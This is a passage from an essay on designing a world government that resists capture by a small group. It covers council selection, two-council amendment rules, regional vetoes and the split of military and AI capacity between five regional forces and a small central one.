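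A world body could draw its council from all of humanity. Of 100 members, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. On the V-Dem Institute's count, about 72 would live under autocratic governments, which might threaten their families if they chose a constitution that protected elections. The body could let members vote in secret and move their families abroad while they served. It could also require two successive councils to approve any amendment, so that a group that had influenced one council would have to wait and influence the next one too. This rule would also make a bad constitution harder to change.

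### Regional vetoes and regional forces

The capture of a world government would be less dangerous if that government did not control most of the world's weapons. It could leave them with, say, five regional forces, each with its own officers, data centres and AI suppliers, and ask for their help when it needed it. A group that captured the headquarters would then control the inspectors and courts but very few soldiers. Unlike rival blocs with no common government, the regions would accept the same laws and inspections and would have agreed in advance when to fight together.

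Each region could also have a veto over the use of force on its territory. If a small group captured the centre, an elected regional government could lawfully keep the centre's machines out. But a usurper who had seized a regional government could use the same veto to protect himself, as a permanent member of the Security Council can today. To prevent this, an accused region could lose its vote while the other four decided. A captured centre might then invent an accusation to silence a region that opposed it, so an independent court would have to examine the evidence first.

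Requiring all the regions to agree makes both capture and justified action less likely. Suppose each of the four other regions has a 20 per cent chance of refusing to join a justified operation against a rogue state. If all four had to agree, the operation would go ahead only 41 per cent of the time. If three were enough, it would go ahead 82 per cent of the time, but the chance that enough regions had leaders who wanted autocracy would rise from 0.16 to 2.7 per cent. These figures again assume that the regions are independent of one another.

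Like rival blocs, regional forces would not protect people from their own rulers. On the same assumption as before, the chance that at least one of five regional leaders wanted autocracy would be 67 per cent. The regions would also be very unequal, as one containing the United States or China could have more AI than several others combined.

The centre could keep a small force for emergencies. If it had 10 per cent of the world's military strength and each region had 18 per cent, any one region could resist a captured centre. The central force could also reach a small country within hours of a coup, while regional governments were still debating. To disarm the United States or China, it would need the help of several regions, whose governments would have to be willing to fight a great power.
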